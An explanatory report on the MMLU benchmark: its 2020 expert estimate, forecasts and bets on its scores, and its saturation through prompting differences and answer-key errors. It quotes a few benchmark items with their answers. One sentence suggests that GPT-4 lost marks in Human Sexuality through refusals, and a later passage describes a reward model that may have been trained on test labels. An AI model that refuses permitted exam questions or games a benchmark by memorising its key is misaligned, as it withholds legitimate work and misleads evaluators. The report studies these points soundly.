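# The 2020 MMLU paper's view of headroom and how fast the benchmark was saturated

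## What the 2020 paper measured and how much room it saw for improvement

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a multiple-choice test for language models, the AI systems that learn to predict text and underlie chatbots. It covers 57 school, university and professional subjects. Every question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the test in September 2020 in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. OpenAI's GPT-3, then the best-known large model, answered 43.9% of the questions correctly, and they put expert level at about 89.8%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% thirty months later.

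A benchmark's headroom is the gap between the best current score and the highest score thought attainable. A benchmark is saturated when top models score so close to that ceiling that their results no longer reliably distinguish them. The 2020 MMLU paper contains less about headroom than one might assume, but whether the benchmark's saturation should have surprised anyone depends partly on that material.

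### GLUE and SuperGLUE

The MMLU paper followed two benchmarks that had run out of room for improvement. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) appeared in 2018 with nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best average score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by May 2019, when *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) estimated how much headroom remained. Paid online workers received brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and the human score was based on the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test items from each task. The human average was 87.1, and by early July the best system had scored 88.4.

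That last figure comes from Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, which introduced a harder successor. Their best baseline averaged 71.5 against a human estimate of 89.8, and they believed the gaps on the individual tasks would be "challenging to close". Five months after the May release, Google's T5 model stood at 88.9, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Microsoft's DeBERTa then passed the human figure with 90.3, as *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records. (SuperGLUE's human figure and MMLU's expert estimate are both 89.8. This is a coincidence.)

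Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that benchmarks like SuperGLUE were missing important parts of language understanding. The SuperGLUE team had excluded anything that needed specialist knowledge, such as medical notes, because they wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve. But developers were training models on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and a large part of the web. That text contains a lot of medicine, law and physics, which the existing language benchmarks hardly tested. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to test knowledge of these subjects.

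### The questions and the scoring

Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. These include practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination, questions from undergraduate courses, and questions that accompany Oxford University Press books. The test set has 14,079 of the questions, with at least 100 per subject. The subjects are grouped into humanities, social sciences, STEM and a category for everything else, which includes medicine, accounting and nutrition. Several subjects are tested at more than one level, such as elementary, high school and college mathematics.

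One microeconomics question asks for one reason governments discourage monopolies. The options are that producers lose surplus while consumers gain it, that monopoly prices keep production efficient but reduce allocative efficiency, that monopolists do little research, and that consumers lose surplus because prices rise and output falls. The last option is correct. Answering takes some vocabulary and a little reasoning about who gains and who loses. A student who had only partly learned the material could plausibly pick the second option.

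The standard procedure is 5-shot prompting. The model receives a line announcing multiple-choice questions about the subject, then five solved questions, then the question it must answer, ending with the word "Answer:". The five examples are the same for every question in a subject, and the model gets no further training on them. The evaluator then compares the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next piece of text and counts the most probable letter as its answer. A model that put 40% on D and 35% on B in the monopoly question would get full credit. The model writes no reasoning that has to be read or graded, so the test takes little compute to run and is easy to score.

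Because the questions were public, they could have appeared in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. The paper tested for this by checking whether GPT-3 did better in subjects whose question text was more predictable to it, as it would if it had memorised the questions. GPT-3 tended to do worse in those subjects (a correlation of −0.56 with few-shot prompting). The paper treats this as evidence against exact memorisation, and it lists the question sources so that later developers could avoid them.

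### What the models scored

Three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, about the same as random guessing. The largest, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored 43.9% with solved examples and 37.7% without them. The best result in the paper was 48.9%, from UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with further training on other question-answering datasets. It had only 11 billion parameters, and its smallest variant, with 60 million, scored 29.3%. The paper concluded that size was a key factor but not the only one.

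Accuracy rose sharply within the GPT-3 family, from chance to 43.9%, but it is uncertain how large an increase in model size this took. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the smaller models' sizes as 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, although OpenAI had not published the sizes. EleutherAI, an open research group, ran OpenAI's models on several other tests and compared the results with the figures in the GPT-3 paper. The closest matches were 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. This evidence is only suggestive, but if those sizes are right, the rise came over a 26-fold increase in size instead of a 13-fold one, with no measurement in between.

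GPT-3's performance was also very uneven. It ranged from 69% in US Foreign Policy to 26% in College Chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects were heavy on mathematics or calculation. It scored 47.4% on College Medicine but only 29.9% on Elementary Mathematics, which people usually learn first. The paper suggests that the model picked up facts more readily than procedures. For example, it could expand the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations, but it completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. It also did poorly on Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, which the paper describes as a concern because future systems should follow laws and human values.

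Nor did the model's confidence track its accuracy well. A calibrated model that is 70% confident on average should be right about 70% of the time. Without solved examples, GPT-3's average confidence in a subject could be off by as much as 24 percentage points; with them, by up to 14. Asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, it chose 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence. (The answer is 46.)

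The trade press took these results as evidence of how much language models understand. Synced (2020), in *New Multitask Benchmark Suggests Even the Best Language Models Don't Have a Clue*, wrote that they understood "not a lot". The average score can't really support a claim about understanding in either direction, because it combines quite different abilities. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of 1,000 openly available models and concluded that the overall score mainly reflects factual retrieval and, to a lesser extent, reasoning. If so, a model could score much higher than GPT-3 while remaining poor at the calculations GPT-3 failed at.

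### The expert estimate

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" reported two human accuracy figures to show how much room was left for improvement. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, scored 34.5% without any specialist background. The expert figure of 89.8% was an estimate, since no experts took the test. It averaged the accuracy of real candidates at the 95th percentile of the exams from which the questions came, such as around 87% for the medical licensing exam, with what the paper called educated guesses where such data was unavailable.

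This number describes a composite candidate who doesn't exist in reality, one in the top 5% in medicine, law, accounting, virology and every other subject. Higher scores are possible, since some candidates do better than the 95th percentile, but wrong answer keys limit how high anyone can score. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions contain errors.

The guessed parts are harder to assess because the paper does not list which subjects rest on exam data and which on judgement. If half the questions relied on guesses, and those guesses were ten points too high on average, the true figure would be 84.8%. These inputs are invented, but errors of that size seem quite possible, and they are much larger than the sampling error in the models' scores. With 14,079 questions, GPT-3's 43.9% is uncertain by less than a point from the choice of questions alone.

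Later tests in other languages used better human data. *KMMLU* (2024), a Korean counterpart built from original Korean exams, has results from human test-takers for about 90% of its exams, with an average accuracy of 62.6%. *An Improved Traditional Chinese Evaluation Suite for Foundation Model* (2024) reports a human average of 68.2%. The questions and candidates differ from MMLU's, so neither figure applies directly to it, but they suggest that an ordinary prepared candidate would score well below 89.8%. The Korean team also treated 80% as roughly the minimum for an expert and expected the best experts to come close to 100%. An estimate in the high eighties for strong specialists is therefore reasonable, but the evidence doesn't support precision to a tenth of a percentage point.

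Others who reused the number left out some of this uncertainty. The results table of *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, lists 89.8% as "Average human expert performance", which a reader could easily take for a measurement, though the paper's text calls it an estimate. MMLU's documentation has also drawn broader criticism. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and placed MMLU last, at 5.5 on a scale where 10 is reasonably good. Most of those practices concern code, documentation and upkeep, so the low score isn't direct evidence against the 89.8%.

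### How much headroom there was

Since guessing already earns 25%, the fair way to measure progress is from chance to expert level. For GPT-3 this gives (43.9 − 25) / (89.8 − 25) = 18.9 / 64.8, or about 29% of the way. The same calculation for the other scores:

| | Accuracy | Share of the way from chance to expert estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three smaller GPT-3 models | 24.9–26.0% | about 0–2% |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 34.5% | 15% |
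| Largest GPT-3 | 43.9% | 29% |
| UnifiedQA | 48.9% | 37% |
| Expert-level estimate | 89.8% | 100% |

The weakness of the expert estimate hardly affects how much room for improvement there was in 2020. GPT-3 had covered 32% of the distance from random guessing to expert level if experts score 85%, and 27% if they score 95%, so most of the distance remained in either case. The estimate matters more near the top of the scale, where an error of a few points determines whether a score like GPT-4's 86.4% is above or below expert level.

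### What the authors said about progress

Only some of the paper's remarks on headroom concern the future. The abstract's statement that the best models "still need substantial improvements" on every one of the 57 tasks correctly described models in 2020, and it remains true regardless of how quickly models improved afterward.

Hendrycks and colleagues made one real prediction about the test itself, that it was "likely to be an enduring and informative goalpost" because success would demand broad knowledge and expert-level problem solving. They did not say how long it would have to last to count as enduring. The paper's only comparison is with GLUE and SuperGLUE. It says models reached human level on each within about a year, so outlasting those two is a modest ambition. The argument also rests entirely on the questions being hard and broad. That is a reason to expect a large initial gap,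 but models had just nearly closed the gap on SuperGLUE in five months, even though its designers had thought it would be hard to close.

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" called it "unclear whether simply scaling up existing language models will solve the test". It cited research by Kaplan and colleagues from earlier in 2020, according to which a tenfold increase in model size calls for about five times as much data. Models with trillions of parameters would be enormously expensive, and text on esoteric subjects might run short, since people write far less about them than about everyday matters.

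"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" also tested whether more training on a weak subject would raise scores. RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, scored 32.8% on Professional Law after training on about 2,000 extra law questions. It scored 36.1% when its general training was first extended with about 1.6 million summaries of legal cases. The paper cautiously concluded that more relevant text can help but "may not be enough" for a substantial gain in models of the time. The experiment is weak evidence even for that conclusion, because RoBERTa-base has under 250 million parameters, at least 700 times fewer than the largest GPT-3, and the paper's GPT-3 results had shown small models failing where a large one did not.

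The worry about scaling was reasonable in 2020 but partly misplaced, because it assumed that progress would come through ever larger models. In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6%, 7.6 points above Gopher, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Chinchilla was a quarter the size of Gopher but was trained on far more text. Scores could therefore improve without trillions of parameters, and there was enough text to reach at least that level.

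Hendrycks and colleagues did not predict when models would reach expert level or how fast scores would rise, and their data would have been a poor basis for either prediction. Only one GPT-3 model scored above chance, so the GPT-3 results show no trend to extend. The smallest and largest UnifiedQA models allow a crude estimate. Accuracy rose 19.6 points over a 183-fold increase in size, or nearly nine points per tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching the expert level of 89.8% would take a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters. This calculation is not in the paper, and it ignores improvements in training methods and data.

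## Forecasts and bets on MMLU scores, 2020 to 2022, and how they turned out

Between 2020 and 2022, other people predicted what MMLU scores would be by certain dates, on forecasting websites, in a paid contest, in a public bet and in a large tournament. Most predictions were too low, though by very different amounts.

### Open-ended questions on Metaculus

On 28 September 2020, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, opened a question about the benchmark called *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions*. It asks users to predict a date instead of a score. The question was still open in mid-2025, when the median of 86 forecasters was 28 July 2025. GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% more than two years earlier, so "competency" presumably meant more than an average in the mid-eighties. Forecasters could revise their answers at any time, so the 2025 median doesn't show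 what they expected in 2020.

Metaculus also made MMLU part of its definition of general AI. The question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020, shortly before the MMLU paper appeared, so the MMLU condition must have been added later. One version of the criteria requires an average of at least 90% on MMLU. *When will the first general AI system*, a copy of the question on another site, also requires at least 75% in every subject. The same system would have to pass a Turing test, solve programming problems and assemble a model car. In early 2025, the median forecast for such a system was April 2030.

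That isn't a forecast of when a model would reach 90% on MMLU. A system has to meet every condition in the definition, including the hardest, so someone could expect 90% on MMLU in two years and general AI in twenty without contradicting themselves. A 2022 forecasting tournament included a similar question, with competence across fields of expertise as one of four conditions. Rose Hadshar gives the median answers as 2060 for generalist forecasters and 2046 for experts, but we can't infer much about MMLU from those dates either.

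### The Hypermind contest of August 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the MMLU paper, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The contest produced the first forecasts of specific MMLU scores by specific dates. Participants predicted the best score on MMLU and three other benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probability distributions, which made it possible to check their stated uncertainty as well as their central guess.

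A score counted if it appeared in a paper or an official announcement from an AI lab, even if the model was unreleased. Models specifically trained on MMLU data were ineligible. Metaculus later adopted these rules for its own forecasts and quotes them in *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*.

When the contest began, the best score was a little under 50%. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was 57.1%, a gain of about eight points in ten months. DeepMind's Gopher passed that in December 2021 with 60.0%, and Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March 2022 on the leaderboard used for the contest (67.6% in DeepMind's paper). That score was 10.4 points above the median and outside the range to which the forecasters had given a 90% probability. They missed by even more on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where they predicted 12.7% and the best model reached 50.3%.

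When the contest's forecasts came in, Steinhardt, an author of the MMLU paper, wrote that they implied faster progress on broad specialised knowledge than he would have expected. So a year after the paper's publication, his own forecast would have been less accurate than the participants'.

### How Chinchilla beat a model four times its size

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and Gopher has 280 billion, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 300 billion for Gopher. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the two models needed about the same amount.

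To find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between size and data, DeepMind trained more than 400 smaller models. One of its analyses fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the part of the loss that remains no matter how large the model is or how much data it trains on. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text.

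For Gopher, the second term is about 0.05 and the third about 0.25, so most of its avoidable loss came from having too little text. For Chinchilla, they are about 0.08 and 0.16. Cutting the number of parameters to a quarter raised the loss by 0.03, while the additional text lowered it by 0.09. The constants are estimates, but they show why a smaller model could reach a lower loss.

The research cited in the MMLU paper had suggested that training data should grow fivefold with every tenfold increase in model size, but DeepMind concluded that it should grow tenfold. Someone who forecast MMLU scores from the size of future models would therefore not have predicted Chinchilla's score. Even knowing DeepMind's formula in 2021 would have helped only somewhat, since it predicts loss rather than exam scores and can't be used on its own to convert a 0.06 improvement in loss into a 7.5-point gain on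 MMLU.

### Excuses for the forecasters

Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, and 60 to 70 people took part, so the average payout was around $20 per benchmark per year, which doesn't pay for much research. But low effort doesn't explain why the forecasts for MMLU and MATH were both too low. The same people, under the same incentives, overestimated the result on a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberate manipulation, predicting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

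Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which is a better excuse for the miss. Eli Lifland, a participating forecaster, complained about the limit in his notes on the MMLU question. He later guessed that, without the limit, there was a 40% chance his 90% interval would have included the result. A bell-shaped forecast centred on 57.1% would need a standard deviation of at least 6.3 points for its 90% interval to include 67.5%, which would have been reasonable for a benchmark with so few results.

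The limit on the width of forecasters' distributions can explain some of the overconfidence, but not why the median forecast was ten points too low. Lifland's own MMLU forecast was more pessimistic than the crowd's. Steinhardt also paid a separate group of experienced forecasters, Samotsvety, to predict MATH scores without that limit, and progress was again faster than forecast.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's bet

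In April 2022, shortly after Chinchilla's release, a post on the forum LessWrong estimated an over 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against this view. The bet was that no more than one of seven events would happen by a given date. One event was a model scoring above 80% on every MMLU task. The others included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a training run using hardware worth a billion dollars, and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away.

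Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500 on the period up to 1 January 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the period up to 1 January 2030. The first bet made sense for Barnett and Besiroglu if they thought they had more than a 50% chance of winning. The second required only a chance above 25%, and Barnett wrote that he expected to lose it. Both bets covered all seven events, so neither gives a separate probability for the MMLU condition.

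GPT-4's 86.4% in March 2023 did not establish that it had met that condition, because the score was an average over 57 subjects. A model could score 92% in 40 subjects and about 73% in the other 17 and still average 86.4%. Chance can also lower a score, especially in the smallest subjects, which have only 100 test questions each. A model with a true accuracy of 86.4% in one of these would get 80 or fewer right about one time in twenty. In a subject where the answer key has many errors, even a model that answered every question correctly might not reach 80%. Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had passed 80% in all 57.

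He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, although he didn't think he had lost yet. He expected to lose, and thought that a win would probably depend on a technicality. He had already lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50% in mid-2022, when Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% on MATH, and by that November he thought he would probably lose.

Barnett also criticized the MMLU condition. He had thought guessing would score 20%, when it scores 25%, and he later realized that the existing trend pointed to scores above 90% within a few years. The mistake about guessing is small, but it suggests that he had not looked closely at the test before betting on it.

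Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, in an update with no stated reason. Waiting longer would probably not have helped, because AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, before the first deadline. After that, one more event from the list would have been enough to lose the bet.

### Three forecasts for June 2023

After the first Hypermind result, Steinhardt decided to make his own forecasts. On 17 July 2022 he published one for the best MMLU score as of 30 June 2023, based on an hour's discussion with his research group. He wrote out each step of his reasoning, which makes it unusually easy to check.

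He started with the rate of progress. From GPT-3 in July 2020 to Chinchilla in March 2022, the best score without further training on the task had risen from 43.9% to 67.5%, or about 1.2 points a month. Progress on benchmarks often slows after early gains, so he assumed 75% of that rate for the next year:

1.2 × 12 × 0.75 = 10.8 points

Next he looked at what existing models could do between them. Minerva was a language model with extra training on mathematical and technical text. On MMLU's science and mathematics subjects it scored 75.0% when it answered each question many times and took the most common answer. Chinchilla scored 54.9% on the same subjects, which are 19 of the 57. A model with Minerva's strength there and Chinchilla's elsewhere would therefore gain

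(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and reach 74.2%. Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that someone would build a model combining the two sets of advantages. He thought that other readily available improvements, such as calculators and better prompting, could take the score to about 79%. Adding the 10.8 points of trend to 74.2% gave 85%, and assuming no slowdown gave 89%.

Finally, he allowed for the possibility of little progress. He counted six language models since the start of 2019 that had broadly advanced the state of the art, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^−1.7, or 18%. His final median forecast was 82%, with a 25% chance that the score would be below 77% and a 25% chance that it would be above 89%.

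This double counts some progress, because Minerva's improvement was part of the general progress that the trend was supposed to capture. Adding 10.8 points to Chinchilla's actual score gives only 78.3%. The higher starting point offset the slowdown that Steinhardt assumed, which didn't happen. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at the 66th percentile of his distribution. Continuing the 1.2-point trend from March 2022 without adjustments would have given 85.5% for June 2023, closer to GPT-4's score than his median was.

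Metaculus opened its version of the question, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), on 4 July 2022. Its users' forecast in mid-July was very similar to Steinhardt's but slightly more optimistic. They also expected 88% by June 2024 and 93% by June 2025. A later Metaculus median of 86.6% almost exactly matched the result, but the July 2022 forecast is more meaningful because the later distribution was so narrow that many forecasters had probably already seen GPT-4's score.

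Hypermind's median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%. Steinhardt said publicly that this seemed too low, since combining Chinchilla and Minerva would already exceed it. Hypermind's forecasters could read his reasoning and had until 14 August, about a month longer than he had. Google's Flan-PaLM passed their July median in October 2022 with 75.2%, and the final result fell far outside Hypermind's distribution.

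A participant in Hypermind's forecasts, commenting on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), suggested some reasons. The forecasters were less informed about AI, and the site displayed current scores, which may have pulled their guesses down. The commenter also wondered whether Hypermind's figures still included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated, in which case the 72.5% forecast was partly a year out of date.

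The same person had not taken part in the MMLU question because they had seen GPT-4's result many months before its release. OpenAI already had the model in August 2022, when Hypermind's forecasts closed. The forecasters were therefore partly guessing what a company had already built and when it would publish the results, which they could not infer from past scores.

In the 2023 review, Steinhardt described his reasoning on MMLU as fairly good. He had correctly expected progress to come from general improvements in language models instead of work aimed at the benchmark. But GPT-4 got its score with ordinary 5-shot prompting, so the better prompting and retrieval of outside information that he had listed contributed nothing. He had also slightly underestimated the gains from scaling. The forecast was accurate partly because these errors cancelled out, and Steinhardt acknowledged that two benchmarks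 were very little evidence of his skill.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest group of forecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts. They discussed their predictions in teams and tried to persuade each other. For MMLU, they forecast the best score in 2024 and in 2030.

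Steinhardt assessed the forecasts in 2023, before the first of those dates. Metaculus users, who had seen GPT-4 by then, gave a 50% chance that the 2024 score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts' 95th percentile. That chance should be only 5% for a well-calibrated forecast, so both the superforecasters and the experts already looked too cautious.

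According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the actual MMLU result a probability of 7.2%, and AI experts had given it 25%. The experts also did better on MATH, giving the actual result 21.4% compared with the superforecasters' 9.3%. Their advantage on MMLU is plausible but may rest on few people, since only nine AI experts answered the tournament's question about the date of advanced AI.

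In the same tournament, the superforecasters expected the cost of green hydrogen to fall to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it was still $7.50, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their MMLU result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with known answers.

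The institute also compared participants with two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule across the resolved questions. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Forecasting Research Institute staff attribute the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

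MMLU scores rose quickly, and neither rule predicts them well over two years. Assuming no change from Chinchilla gives 67.5% for 2024, which GPT-4 had already beaten by almost 19 points. Steinhardt's straight line of 1.2 points a month worked for 2023, but extending it to June 2024 gives 99.9%, which is unattainable on a test with so many errors in its answer key.

| Forecast | Date made | Target date | Median | Outcome |
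|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, date of "competency" on MMLU | Opened September 2020; median from mid-2025 | Open-ended | 28 July 2025 | Still open in mid-2025 |
| Hypermind | August 2021 | 30 June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, at most one of seven events | April 2022 | 1 January 2026 and 1 January 2030 | None (a bet) | Conceded in March and December 2023 |
| Steinhardt | July 2022 | 30 June 2023 | 82% | 86.4% |
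| Metaculus | July 2022 | 30 June 2023 | Slightly above Steinhardt's | 86.4% |
| Hypermind | July 2022 | 30 June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 2024 | Below the outcome | They had given it 7.2% |
| Tournament AI experts | June–October 2022 | 2024 | Below the outcome | They had given it 25% |

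## From GPT-4 to scores above 90%, and what the last few points measure

GPT-4's 86.4% was the best published score at the time, 3.4 points below the MMLU paper's estimate of expert level. Nine months later, Google announced a model that scored above that level, but only with a more elaborate way of answering than GPT-4 had used.

Google had also held the record before GPT-4. Its Flan-PaLM model scored 75.2% in October 2022, and a month later *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reported 75.4% for a variant called Flan-U-PaLM. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The 90.04% for Gemini Ultra comes from *Gemini* (Google's Gemini Team, 2023). OpenAI's later models GPT-4o and o1 scored 88.7% and 91.8%, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a compilation of published scores that gives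 no prompting method for either.

The newest figures come from outside the laboratories. In *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran six recent models once each. The scores ranged from 87.5% to 94.4%, with a median of 92.5%.

| Date | Model | Accuracy | How the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 75.2% | 5-shot |
| November 2022 | Flan-U-PaLM | 75.4% | Written reasoning, most common of several answers |
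| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | 5-shot |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 5-shot |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.04% | Written reasoning, 32 attempts, with a fallback |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 88.7% | Not recorded |
| December 2024 | o1 | 91.8% | Not recorded |
| October 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | Single run by outside testers |

### How prompting changes the score

Gemini Ultra's two scores differ by 6.3 points because Google tested it in two ways. In the standard 5-shot test, a model picks a letter immediately. With chain-of-thought prompting, it writes out its reasoning first. Google had Gemini Ultra do this 32 times per question and used the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed on it. Otherwise, Google used the answer the model gave without reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions.

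Google ran GPT-4 the same way and got 87.29%, less than a point above its 5-shot score. GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points when both models answer immediately, and Gemini Ultra leads by about the same amount when both reason 32 times. The technical report contains all four scores, but Mai and Liang point out in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that a Google blog post compared Gemini Ultra's score with reasoning to GPT-4's score without it.

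Even the four numbers aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI and Google tested different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI got 86.4% from the base model, which was trained only to predict text. Google tested the version that OpenAI offered to outside developers in November 2023.

For HELM, a Stanford project that tests many models under one procedure, Mai and Liang reran 25 models on all 57 subjects. They gave every model the same five solved questions per subject and, as far as possible, the same instructions. GPT-4 dropped from 86.4% to 82.4% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 86.8% to 84.6%. The largest drop was 5.0 points, for Claude 2.1.

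All eight closed models in their table scored below the developers' own figures, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 models that anyone can download scored 0.5 points higher on average than their developers had reported. This looks bad for the closed laboratories, but there are innocent explanations. Some had tested internal versions that outsiders can't use. HELM also required the model to write the letter itself, and models trained as chat assistants tend to answer in sentences. (Mai and Liang had to tell Claude 3 to reply with only a single letter.)

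Other models' scores also vary depending on who ran the test. Google reported 71.8% for the smaller Gemini Pro, HELM measured 70.0%, and another research group got 65.2%, all with five examples. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 88.7% in the compilation above and 87.2% in tests by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. A lead of one or two points therefore means little unless the same people tested both models in the same way.

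### Errors in the answer key

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, 14 experts rechecked 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. They judged whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key listed that option. Where they could, they also looked up the original source. More than 9% of the sampled questions had something wrong. The estimate for the whole test is lower, 6.49%, because the sample gave every subject equal weight and some of the subjects with the highest error rates have few questions.

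Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the sampled questions. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the sample. The official answer to one question was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Logical Fallacies and College Chemistry had errors in more than 20% of questions. In some chemistry questions, a formatting mistake had turned part of the question into option A and pushed out option D. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere in it.

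The experts didn't always agree about what counts as an error. Their agreement was 0.67 in Virology and at least 0.96 in Formal Logic, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The 6.49% is therefore less precise than it looks.

Leaving out the flawed questions raised ten leading models' Virology scores from 55–60% to 86–93%. The evidence that rankings changed is weaker. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to joint first in Virology, but it was 16th on a full leaderboard and joint first among only ten models. Among those ten, it had been eighth. Only 43 sound Virology questions remained in the sample, so the top score of 93% means 40 correct answers and the bottom score of 86% means 37, a difference of three questions.

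One of the other changes can't be due to label errors. GPT-4's score in Human Sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when only sound questions counted. Removing bad questions could cause that drop only if at least 84% of the subject's questions were bad. The two scores come from different test runs, so refusals or a problem with the answer format seem more likely causes.

### The practical ceiling

A model that knew every correct answer would get full marks on the 93.5% of questions that are sound. Where the key is wrong, knowing the answer guarantees losing the point. Where a question is unclear or has two correct options, the model may still happen to choose the official one. The Virology results suggest how often this happens. A model with 60% overall and 40 of the 43 sound questions right would have matched the key on about 20 of the 57 flawed ones, or 35%. At that rate, the ceiling for the whole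 test would be

93.5 + 0.35 × 6.5 = 95.8%

This figure is rough, because Virology is unusual and the two scores come from different runs. By this estimate, Gemini 3.8 Flash's 94.4% is within about a point and a half of the highest score a model could get from knowledge alone.

A score well above the ceiling would be suspicious because it could mean the model had seen the answer key. To reach 98%, a model that answered every sound question correctly would also have to match the key on about 70% of the flawed ones, and knowing the subject doesn't help with that.

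"Are We Done with MMLU?" reports a possible sign of memorisation. In Professional Law and Formal Logic, some models did at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones. The result for law is ambiguous because many of the flawed questions assume US law without saying so. A model that makes the same assumption will give the official answer without having memorised it.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a clearer case on other benchmarks. They tested 114 models, including six reward models, which grade other models' answers. One reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, compared with 38% for its peers. They couldn't tell whether it had been trained on the test data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

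Wrong answer keys probably don't explain all of current models' errors. On MMLU-Redux, the rechecked subset from "Are We Done with MMLU?", Li and colleagues' six models scored between 90.0% and 94.3%.

Those mistakes seem to come mostly from gaps in knowledge. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that selects an option without writing any text. It scored 91.3% on MMLU and 95.0% on MMLU-Redux, the highest of any model they compared. On MathQA, a set of math word problems, it scored 75.0%, lower than all 19 language models in the study. A system that can't work through a calculation can therefore do about as well on MMLU as the best models that can. This fits Paquin and Jain's conclusion that the overall score mainly reflects factual retrieval.

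### Whether MMLU lasted three years

The answer depends on what counts as the end of the benchmark's useful life.

| Event | Date | Months after September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes 85% | March 2023 | 30 |
| A model passes the 89.8% expert estimate | December 2023 | 39 |
| The test no longer reliably separates top models | About December 2024 | About 51 |

The 85% mark was the only one a model reached within three years, and that result relies on OpenAI's own figure. On HELM, neither GPT-4 nor Claude 3 Opus reached 85%.

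Gemini Ultra passed the expert estimate by 0.24 points, or 34 of the 14,042 questions in the commonly used version of the test. The standard error of a 90% score on a test of that length is 0.25 points, so the margin is about the size of the statistical noise, and the uncertainty about the expert estimate itself is much larger. OpenAI's o1 passed the estimate more convincingly a year later.

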